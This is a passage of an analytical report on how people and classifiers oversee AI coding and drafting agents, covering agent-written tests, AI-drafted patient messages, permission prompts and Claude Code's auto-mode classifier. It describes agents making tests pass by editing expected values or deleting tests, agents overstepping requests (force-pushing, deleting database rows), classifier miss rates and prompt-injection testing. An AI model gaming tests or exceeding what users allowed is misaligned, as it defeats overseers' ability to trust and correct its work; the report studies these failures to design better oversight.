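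The next table combines their July figures with results from *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* for pull requests whose main purpose was testing:

| Agent | All pull requests that touched tests, July 2025 | Pull requests mainly about tests | Share of these merged | Human comments on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 58% | 2,029 | 84% | 0.02 |
| Cursor | 23% | 37 | 62% | 0.11 |
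| Devin | 34% | 117 | 50% | 0.44 |
| Claude Code | 55% | 6 | 50% | 1.67 |
| Copilot | 44% | 167 | 37% | 1.50 |

Codex's test changes averaged one human comment per fifty pull requests, the same as its documentation changes, so its 84% merge rate is weak evidence of the tests' quality. Claude Code's 50% rate is based on only six pull requests. Pull requests that included tests weren't generally more likely to be merged. Projects merged about 85% of Codex's closed pull requests with tests and 86% of those without, while for Devin the figures were 44% and 61%.

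After an agent opens a pull request, people or agents often rework its tests. Among pull requests that included tests from the start, Haque and colleagues found later changes to the original test files in 59% of Devin's, 45% of Copilot's and 4% of Codex's. Codex's figure may be low because its tests needed less work or because fewer people looked at them.

Reviewers can't assume that the tests in an agent's pull request test its new code. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, measured coverage in merged pull requests with and without the agent's test changes. The agent's tests raised coverage of the lines it had added in 23 of 64 Java pull requests (36%) and 136 of 605 Python ones (22%). In Java, the older tests often covered every new line already. In Python, about three quarters of the pull requests with no gain had added tests, but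 these ran other parts of the program. Error-handling lines were the least tested, with more than 80% of them unreached in both languages.

### Changing and deleting existing tests

Adding a test is largely self-contained, but to change or delete one, an agent has to understand what the test was checking and why that check should change. *Testing with Coding Agents* compared agent-supported and human pull requests of similar size within the same Java projects. The agent-supported ones had about 1.5 times the odds of adding tests, roughly 25% lower odds of modifying them, and 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting them.

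The lower rate of editing may be a problem, because some tests need to change when the code does. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, gave agents 314 past code changes from ten Java projects and asked them to update the tests. The agents tended to run the tests and repair whatever failed. This approach misses stale tests, which still pass but don't check the new behaviour. In one case, developers had changed how jsoup, a library for reading web pages, adds line breaks. An existing test kept passing because it stripped out all line breaks before comparing the text, so the developers rewrote it. The agents averaged about 36% at finding stale tests, on a measure that penalises both missed tests and wrong guesses.

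Repairing a failing test is also risky. When the developer corrects the shop's discount, somebody has to change the expected price in the test from €180 to €170. Suppose an agent later reorganises the pricing code and accidentally brings back the 10% rate. The test fails, and the agent can make it pass by changing €170 back to €180. Both edits change one number and make the test pass, so a reviewer needs the specification to tell that the first corrects a mistake and the second hides one.

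Deleting tests can also make a failing check pass. Dipongkor and colleagues counted 82 deleted tests and 31 added ones in Java pull requests where the agent's tests didn't increase coverage and the older tests didn't already cover everything. This group contains at most 41 pull requests, so a few large clean-ups could explain the imbalance. Deleting a test is also often the right choice. *Testing with Coding Agents* cites earlier research which found that human developers delete failing tests more often than they repair them, usually because the code they tested no longer exists.

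### Separate rules for adding, editing and deleting

A single rule for "test changes" puts all of this work in one risk tier, although a new test leaves the existing checks in place and an edit or deletion can weaken them. TestGen-LLM already respected the difference, since it added tests and kept every existing one. A project could write the difference into its gate:

| Change | What a program should check | What a person should decide |
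|---|---|---|
| Add a test | It passes repeatedly and fails on an inserted fault | Whether the expected value matches the specification |
| Edit a test | Whether the old version passes on the new code | Whether the intended behaviour has changed |
| Delete a test | Which mutants no remaining test catches | Whether the feature has gone or another test covers it |

The lightest rule can apply to added tests, but the discount example is a reason not to approve them all without review. A team without time to check every expected value could label the tests that an agent derived from the current code. When a labelled test later fails, the team would ask the developer whether the change was intended instead of blocking the merge. Meta asks the same question about catching tests. Labelling would have spared the developer who corrected the discount from a blocked merge, but it wouldn't have revealed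 the wrong rate any sooner.

Edits to tests need the closest review when the agent also changes the code under test, because it is then changing both the product and the standard for judging it. The reviewer should see the old test's result on the new code before looking at the edited test. If the agent deletes a test, it should give a reason that someone can verify, such as the commit that removed the feature.

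File-path limits like `allowed-files` can't enforce these rules, because all three kinds of change may occur in the same file. A program can instead compare the names of the tests before and after, much as Dipongkor and colleagues did to find new ones. A missing name indicates a deletion, and a changed body under the same name indicates an edit. A renamed test will look like a deletion plus an addition, but this only leads to an unnecessary review. The program should also check for edits to shared set-up code and for markers that make the test runner skip a test, since either can disable a test without changing its name or body.

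The human decisions in the table are harder than they sound. Dautovi and Wu had two people judge whether the tests and other evidence in 25 pull requests matched the changes. Their agreement scored only 0.154, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers will probably do better with a narrower question. If the agent has to quote the sentence of the specification behind each expected value, the reviewer of the discount test only has to compare "15%" with €180. An agent that can't find such a sentence has to say so in the pull request.

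## What does approval protect when the output is a draft?

Agents also write cover emails, customer replies, reports and answers to patients, which a person then sends. Deleting a draft harms nobody until it is sent and someone else has a copy.

Suppose the backup project asks its agent to email 4,000 registered users about the new option, and the agent again writes `--retain` instead of `--retention`. A maintainer who spots the mistake in the drafts folder can fix it in seconds. Once the email has gone out, the project can only send a correction, which some people won't read. Some email systems can recall a message, but usually only from mailboxes in the same organisation. The approval gate for this kind of work should therefore come just before the email is sent.

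The person who presses Send approves the recipients and attachments as well as the text. Even an error-free letter about one customer's debts does serious harm if it goes to another customer.

### Letting an agent write but not send

The strongest design gives the agent permission to create drafts but not to send them. Programs reach Outlook mailboxes through Microsoft Graph, an interface with a separate permission for each kind of access. In dcblog.dev's *microsoft graph api access is denied check credentials and try again*, a developer reports that a program with the `Mail.ReadWrite` permission could see his email but not send any until he added `Mail.Send`. An agent with only `Mail.ReadWrite` can leave a reply in the drafts folder, but it can't send the reply even if an attacker plants instructions to do so.

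A team has to check for more than one sending permission. According to Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user*, a program that acts for a signed-in user needs `Mail.Send.Shared` to send from another person's mailbox or a shared one. Customer-service agents often work in shared mailboxes, so checking only for `Mail.Send` could miss their ability to send. Other permissions can let an agent send messages indirectly. For example, an agent that can create calendar events may be able to email anyone by inviting them to a meeting.

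`Mail.ReadWrite` also lets a program change existing drafts, so the agent could alter a draft after a person reads it but before they send it. The mail system should send the exact version that the person approved, just as a code project can tie an approval to one commit.

Hospitals use a similar gate in their patient record systems. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum et al., 2025) describes one at a Dutch university hospital that uses software from Epic, a large supplier of these systems. The clinician sees the patient's message next to a draft by GPT-4 and chooses to start from the draft or from a blank reply. Clinicians have to open the draft as a reply before they can send it, but the software can't ensure that they read it carefully.

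### Delays, previews and batches

Another design holds each message in an outbox for a few minutes after someone presses Send. This helps with mistakes that people notice at once, such as a missing attachment or the wrong recipient. It would not have helped with the option name in the manual, which went unnoticed for four days. This delay, like GitHub's wait timer, does not replace approval.

A preview of the recipients and attachments helps the reviewer catch mistakes that don't show in the text. It should show how many people are on a mailing list and who they are in general terms, mark addresses outside the organisation, and open the attached files. The mail program has to build this preview from the actual message, because a preview based on the agent's description might list "release notes" when the agent had attached the customer database.

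Batch review lets one person approve many drafts at once. It works well when a program fills in a fixed template, because the reviewer can check the wording once and look only at the names and dates in each draft. It is much weaker when the agent writes each message separately. If a reviewer reads 20 of 200 such drafts and finds no faults, as many as 26 of the 200 could still be faulty, at 95% confidence.

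These designs determine who can send a message and what that person sees beforehand, but that person can still miss a false sentence. The closest studies of whether people notice such errors come from medicine.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

In a 2025 simulation in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians from one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area to answer 18 patient messages. Each message came with an AI-written draft reply, and four drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

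According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, which summarises the study, the physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, and the average was about 13, so no single difficult case explains the result. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

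The study is small, and physicians may be more careful with real patients. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and someone who sees an error only once in a hundred drafts might pay less attention. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the study didn't measure how many mistakes they would have made writing their own replies.

### How a draft influences its reviewer

One possible reason for the misses is anchoring, in which a first suggestion influences a later judgment. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, observed something like it among nine ophthalmologists in India who answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told GPT-4o what to change in its draft.

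One of the doctors normally tells patients to wait two weeks after surgery before washing their hair. The draft said one week, and he left it because it was "not completely wrong". He had noticed the difference, so pointing it out would not have helped. Other doctors also let such advice stand, and one worried that the drafts were changing how doctors think.

A study of mammograms measured this pull more directly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and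 19.8%.

Choosing a rating on a fixed scale is quite different from checking a letter. According to the review, none of the studies it identified tested whether fluent AI text makes people more likely to accept errors. Such an effect seems plausible, but a letter also contains specific statements that its reader can compare with the patient's record.

Some evidence also favours drafts. In the ophthalmology experiment, other doctors rated the answers without being told how they were written. Answers written from scratch received 14 harmful ratings, compared with 7 for directly edited drafts and 5 for drafts changed by instruction. The answers based on drafts also scored higher for accuracy and completeness, but they were almost four times as long, so the raters could probably guess which were which. Still, a team should compare reviewed drafts with what its staff would otherwise have sent,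 since people also make mistakes without drafts.

Review can also work much better than it did in the Baltimore–Washington simulation. *For the record*, a review article on software that drafts medical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes made by speech recognition. Such errors may be easier to spot because a misheard word often makes no sense, and a clinician who was in the room remembers the conversation. According to the article, omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. Some of the faulty drafts in the simulation had harmful omissions.

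### Where the time savings come from

In the ophthalmology experiment, doctors took an average of 52.0 seconds to write an answer from scratch and 27.9 seconds when they could edit a draft directly. They changed 34 of the 144 drafts, and these averaged 50.2 seconds, about as long as writing from scratch. The other 110 must have averaged about (144 × 27.9 − 34 × 50.2)/110 = 21 seconds. Nearly all the time saved came from drafts that the doctors did not change.

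Doctors took longer when they told the model what to change. Answers revised this way took 85.3 seconds, partly because each needed 2.6 instructions on average and the doctor had to check every new version.

In hospitals, the savings have been much smaller. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial at Stanford. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) reports a later study of a large health system in New York. The table compares their results with those from the Dutch hospital and the experiment in India.

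| Study | Participants | Use of the drafts | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | 162 clinical staff | 20% used on average | No change in reading or writing time |
| Mandal and colleagues | 75 clinical staff | 19.4% used | Turnaround 6.76% shorter with a draft |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | 100 clinicians | 58% of replies began from the draft | No significant difference |
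| Sharma and colleagues | 9 ophthalmologists, direct editing | 76% submitted unchanged | 27.9 seconds instead of 52.0 |

The 58% figure from the Dutch hospital overstates how useful the drafts were. In more than half of the replies that began from a draft, less than a tenth of the final wording matched the draft. Clinicians made real use of the draft in 227 of 919 replies (25%). The median writing time for these replies was 74 seconds, compared with 88 seconds for those written from scratch. But clinicians also spent longer reading before they began, 53 seconds compared with 34, which cancelled the gain.

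Unused drafts also take time. The New York system produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. If staff used drafts for about a fifth of their replies, they used only about four of every 100 drafts. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading a draft along with the patient's message adds 135% to reading time. The researchers recommend producing drafts only for the kinds of message where staff are likely to use them. The 6.76% saving may partly reflect selection, since staff could use drafts for easy messages and write the difficult replies themselves.

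These field studies used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer systems may do better. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians compared drafts for 51 messages and expected to spend less effort editing those from two models managed by their own institution than those from Epic, but the study did not time any editing. However, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research on 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The research compared AI drafts with real replies and concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply from scratch.

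Drafts may have benefits besides saving time. The Stanford staff reported a lower task load and less exhaustion even though they saved no time. The Indian doctors also found writing from scratch the most demanding method, partly because they worried about forgetting something.

### What a low editing rate can mean

Organisations often track how many drafts people change before sending, because the mail system can count this automatically. A low rate can mean that the drafts are good or that reviewers aren't reading them carefully.

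Suppose a share *p* of the drafts is faulty, and reviewers correct a share *d* of the faulty drafts and change a share *f* of the sound ones as a matter of taste. The editing rate is then *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*. The ophthalmologists edited 23.6% of the drafts in the direct-editing condition. If they changed no sound drafts (*f* = 0), then 23.6% of the drafts could have been faulty and all of those corrected, or 71% could have been faulty and only a third of those corrected, which is about the share the American physicians caught.

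Other evidence from the experiment makes the worse case unlikely. The other doctors rated most of the finished answers as accurate and safe, and the editing doctors deleted unnecessary detail more than twice as often as they corrected wrong or ambiguous content. But the editing doctors spent 21 seconds on each answer they left unchanged. The answers were about 60 words long, so the doctors had time to read the question and the draft about once, and little time to look anything up.

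A high editing rate is ambiguous too. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a hospital study in which clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. The drafts may have been poor, or the clinicians may have wanted replies in their own style. The questions in the Indian experiment were also more general than most real messages, which often depend on the patient's record.

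The amount of text changed doesn't show whether an edit corrected an error. One draft in the Indian experiment told patients not to eat for six hours before surgery, when two hours was enough. Correcting this takes one word, while deleting a needless sentence about drowsiness changes far more text and corrects nothing. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* similarly criticizes text-similarity scores for giving a single result for a whole note without showing what the clinician changed.

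*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), the paper behind the Dartmouth article, distinguishes two ways a draft can fail. It may need so much editing that it adds to the clinician's work, or it may be poor and reach the patient unedited. The editing rate gives some idea of the first problem but can hide the second. To measure the second, an organisation could have another person check a random sample of drafts sent unchanged. It could also plant faulty drafts among the real ones, as Biro and colleagues did, provided the mail system blocks them from being sent.

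### Warnings about likely errors

A program could check each draft and point the reviewer to doubtful statements. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) describe such a checker, which they built at Stanford. A language model reads the patient's message, the draft, some information from the patient's record, and up to five similar messages with the clinicians' replies. It then decides whether the draft contains an error and, if so, which of 59 kinds.

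The researchers compared the checker with a physician's review of 100 drafts. With access to earlier replies, the checker found 59 of the 102 errors the physician had labelled, compared with only 30 without them. However, the physician's labels did not support 75 of its warnings, more than half of the total.

Suppose a reviewer misses two thirds of errors, as in the simulation, and the checker misses 42%. If their misses are independent and the reviewer acts on every correct warning, 28% of the errors (0.67 × 0.42) would still get through. That would be a large improvement, but it is close to a best case, because the reviewer and the checker may overlook the same subtle errors, and a reviewer who sees many false warnings may start to ignore warnings. Chen and colleagues tested the checker but not whether it helped people catch more errors.

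A warning also wouldn't have helped the doctor who saw the one-week advice and let it stand. A team could ask the reviewer to enter the most important fact, such as the waiting time or the refund amount, before showing the draft. The reviewer would then have an independent answer to compare with the agent's. This would take time, so it makes most sense for messages where one fact matters most. None of the clinical studies above tested this approach.

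### From patient messages to office drafts

Like patient messages, replies to customers are short, arrive in a queue, and often require the reviewer to look up a record to check them. A support worker who approves a promised refund without opening the customer's account could easily miss a wrong amount. But the miss rate of two thirds comes from physicians and four specific errors, so a company shouldn't assume that its own staff will miss the same share. The point about time probably applies better to customer replies, because people in any office save little time if they have to rework most drafts.

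The sender of a cover email usually knows the facts already and can check the text quickly. The more likely mistakes are a wrong recipient or an old version of the attached report, so a good preview may help more than reading the text more closely.

Longer documents need more than a quick read before they are sent. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, including 56 who regularly used AI tools, mostly ChatGPT, for documents such as referral letters and discharge summaries. These users said they checked an average of 70% of the outputs line by line, and 64% of the users had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. People may overstate how carefully they check, so the true share of outputs checked could be lower.

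Many office workers copy text from a chat window into a document. The chat tool can't send anything, so nothing goes out unless a person sends it. But the organisation has no record of which text came from the model or whether anyone checked it. For a report with many figures, the agent could list the source of each figure next to the draft, and the reviewer could open those sources before sending the report.

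## Who should approve, a person or another model?

In the simulation with patient messages, physicians checked 18 drafts and missed two thirds of the faulty ones. Developers who supervise a coding agent may have to answer hundreds of approval requests a day. Anthropic now lets a second AI model, called a classifier, answer most of these requests for the user. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on how carefully people were answering.

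### How people answer frequent prompts

Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission prompts in early 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had reached 97% by August and suggests that many people click without reading.

Users' attempts to avoid approval prompts are better evidence of inattention than their acceptance rate. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The acceptance rate alone can't show inattention, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still accept 99.9% of commands.

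Some approval prompts also give the user very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. For example, someone who approves `python3 setup.py` lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

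Users treat plans differently and reject 39% of them. A plan usually comes once per task and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted. Rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a small change, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans users catch. Still, users evidently read the plans. An organisation that wants real human judgment should therefore ask for it at a few points, on something substantial such as a plan or a finished pull request.

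Limiting what an agent can reach can reduce the number of approval prompts. A sandbox is a closed environment in which commands cannot touch the rest of the computer, so they can run without a prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts with sandboxing, and notes that this works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

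### Careful code reviewers and careless approvals

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They asked how often the developers approved seven kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to files that contain passwords. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who review an agent's code carefully may therefore still approve the commands that produced it without reading them closely.

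These developers gave agents the most freedom in testing and documentation, with 53% letting them work with little supervision on testing and 51% on documentation. But differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, compared with only 2.1% for differences between kinds of work. If a team lets each person decide how much to check, some will probably check the same documentation task much more closely than others.

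Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Most of the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

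For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. If a tool learns from a user's approvals and stops asking about similar actions, it may be relying on approvals the user gave out of fatigue.

People who review agents' pull requests also approve more of them as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers' approval rate for these pull requests was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The pull requests did not get smaller, and the approval rate for human-written ones fell over the same period. The reviewers may have become less careful or learned which agent changes they could trust.

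### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Measuring attention directly requires showing people a dangerous request and seeing whether they refuse it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The classifier then judged the same commands.

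| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands, only slightly more than the 89.0% the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

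However, Anthropic sells the product, and it commissioned and published the study. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose. The dangerous command probably had little to do with the task, which may have made it easier to catch for a classifier that compares each action with the user's request. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this experiment, and a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

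People did much better in another experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which overstepped. The 34 participants who approved each action individually let through 40.3% of the oversteps. They had little time to tire, and the frequent oversteps gave them good reason to stay alert. Real sessions are usually longer and contain far fewer dangerous actions, so developers at work may do worse than these participants, though not necessarily as badly as Anthropic's testers.

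The experiment also tried an automated reviewer that could refer actions to the user. It appears, from the counts, to have referred every overstep, but the 44 participants in this group still approved 46.1% of them. Having a model flag dangerous actions may therefore help little if a tired or hurried person makes the final decision. Rules that participants wrote in advance did even worse. Among the first 94 participants, the share of oversteps blocked was 25 percentage points lower with these rules than when participants reviewed each action.

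Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

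These sessions involved developers' real projects, unlike those in the tester experiment. But users chose their own mode, and people doing risky work on live systems may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions more readily for minor matters, the share of flagged auto-mode sessions with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented nothing. Comparing the number of harmful sessions per 1,000 sessions in each mode would avoid this problem.

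### Giving the person better information

An organisation could improve the approval prompt before giving up on human approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested several prompts, each with 120 unsafe and 120 legitimate requests. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, and 24.2% with one organised around the consequences of the action.

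Most of the improvement came from the additional facts. A plain chronological log with the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the difference between the log and the consequence display could be due to chance. So a prompt for a shell command should at least list the files the command will change and show what the agent has already done. With the consequence display, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, in an experiment where half of all requests were unsafe. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%.

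### How auto mode checks an action

When Claude Code is in auto mode, each action passes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It suspends any permission so broad that it would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule that allows every Python command.
2. It allows actions that only read information and most edits to files in the project folder. Anthropic's reason for allowing the edits is that the user can review them later through version control. A few protected files, including Claude Code's own settings, are exceptions.
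3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. The classifier first gives a quick answer, to block or allow, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier examines the same record again and reasons through it before deciding.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

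The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve something, and instructions planted on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate scan checks what the agent reads for such instructions. This restriction on what the classifier sees also means it can't always tell where a detail came from, such as whether an agent cancelling job `abc123` looked up the ID or invented it.

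Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick first stage had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. With both stages, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%.

The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%, at 95% confidence. The 52 cases also include only actions that an employee had stopped or someone had flagged afterwards, and the classifier might do worse on actions that nobody noticed.

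In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR", and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. The request concerns the pull request but doesn't mention overwriting anything. Vague instructions therefore make the classifier's job harder as well as the agent's.

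### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of which are dangerous. The full classifier would wrongly block 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless ones, about 40, and miss 17% of the ten dangerous ones, or 1.7 on average. The table compares this with the first stage alone and with a person who performs like Anthropic's testers:

| Approver | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
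|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |
| Person at the testers' average | 1.4 | 8.6 | Not reported |

The second stage prevents about 800 interruptions and lets through one more dangerous action. This is worthwhile if the damage would be small, but not if one of the ten dangerous actions would delete the only copy of a customer database. The interval for the full classifier's miss rate is 9% to 30%, so it would miss between 0.9 and 3 of the ten. The person's row comes from a different and probably easier set of commands, so it is only a rough comparison.

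About five in six of the classifier's blocks would be mistaken, because harmless actions are much more common than harmful ones. This is tolerable as long as the agent only has to retry once after a mistaken block. If every block interrupted a person instead, most of the interruptions would be unnecessary, and the person might go back to approving actions by habit.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked something in roughly 10% of sessions at Gusto, a business software company and Anthropic customer. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. If a typical session contained 26 actions, all harmless, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would cause a block in about 10% of sessions. Gusto would have to check a sample of the blocked actions to estimate how many were dangerous.

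Two outside companies also tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on a mix of attacks that Anthropic had and had not seen. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with no permission checks, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so this test gives little information about the classifier.

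### The default settings in late 2026

Claude Code used to ask before each file write and shell command by default, but that default no longer applies to most interactive use. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and made it generally available on 10 July. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), based on a check of the software on 12 November, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

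Manual mode is still the default for sessions that a script starts with `claude -p`, for programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, and for a configuration meant for health data under US privacy law. If the backup project used Claude Code for its nightly documentation job, a script would probably start it and nobody would be awake to answer a prompt, so the maintainers would have to choose a mode themselves. For a job this narrow, they could use `dontAsk`, which refuses everything except reading and the actions they have approved in advance.

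### A safe action can produce a wrong page

The classifier is meant to stop actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Like GitHub's write job, it does not check whether a manual is accurate. If an agent changes `--keep` to `--retain` in the backup manual, or writes a test that expects the wrong discount, the edit never reaches the classifier, because the manual page and the test are ordinary files in the project folder.

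Auto mode protects some later gates. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier by default blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, approving its own pull request, or switching off automatic checks. It also blocks the agent from deleting or disabling tests that guard security features.

But the default rules now let the agent push commits straight to the project's main branch, which earlier versions blocked. In a repository without branch protection, the agent could put `--retain` into the shared manual without opening a pull request. Anyone who switches to auto mode should check that branch protection requires a review, or add a rule that makes Claude Code ask before every push.

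A user can also tell the agent "don't push", and the classifier will enforce the instruction. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time to find the instruction, so the restriction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

Some of Anthropic's customers still have a person check certain actions. An engineer at Gusto checks every tool call when he works on live infrastructure. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails, and an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reads the agent's code reviews before they go to colleagues. Anthropic chose these examples for its own site, but the division makes sense because a classifier can usually recognise an attempt to send an email, while the sender is better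 placed to know whether the email is true and whether the recipient should have it.

### AI reviewers of pull requests

Other AI systems do try to judge whether a change is correct. They read a pull request and comment on possible faults, and some may approve it. Meta's RADAR goes furthest, but it accepts only changes that have also passed its other filters.

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied review bots on agents' pull requests in AIDev. They compared pull requests that had received comments but no formal approval, rejection or request for changes:

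| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that review bots should support human reviewers rather than replace them. This is sensible, but the merge rates are weak evidence for it. A person who comments on a pull request is already interested in it, while a pull request with comments only from bots may be one that no maintainer wanted, and so unlikely to be merged even if the bots' comments were excellent. A good reviewer might also lower the merge rate by finding real faults.

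They also examined the comments on the 98 pull requests that had only bot comments and were closed without merging. In 60.2% of these, fewer than about a third of the comments concerned a serious problem, such as a crash, a security hole or poor performance. They suggest that this noise contributed to the closures, but they did not examine the comments on the 127 merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy. They also classified the comments with keywords designed for code, so a comment that a manual gives the wrong option name would probably have counted as noise, even though a documentation reviewer should find such errors. The bots included ordinary security scanners as well as language models, and all the data come from 2025, so newer reviewers may well do better.

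### How often people review agents' pull requests

Human review can only catch problems if it happens, and in one study agents' pull requests were reviewed less often than people's. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, compared 2,232 merged pull requests by contributors with no formal role in the projects. Someone other than the author had reviewed 82.7% of the human-written pull requests and 63.6% of the agents'. After adjusting for size, tests and the project's popularity, they found that the odds of review were 63.7% lower for an agent's pull request.

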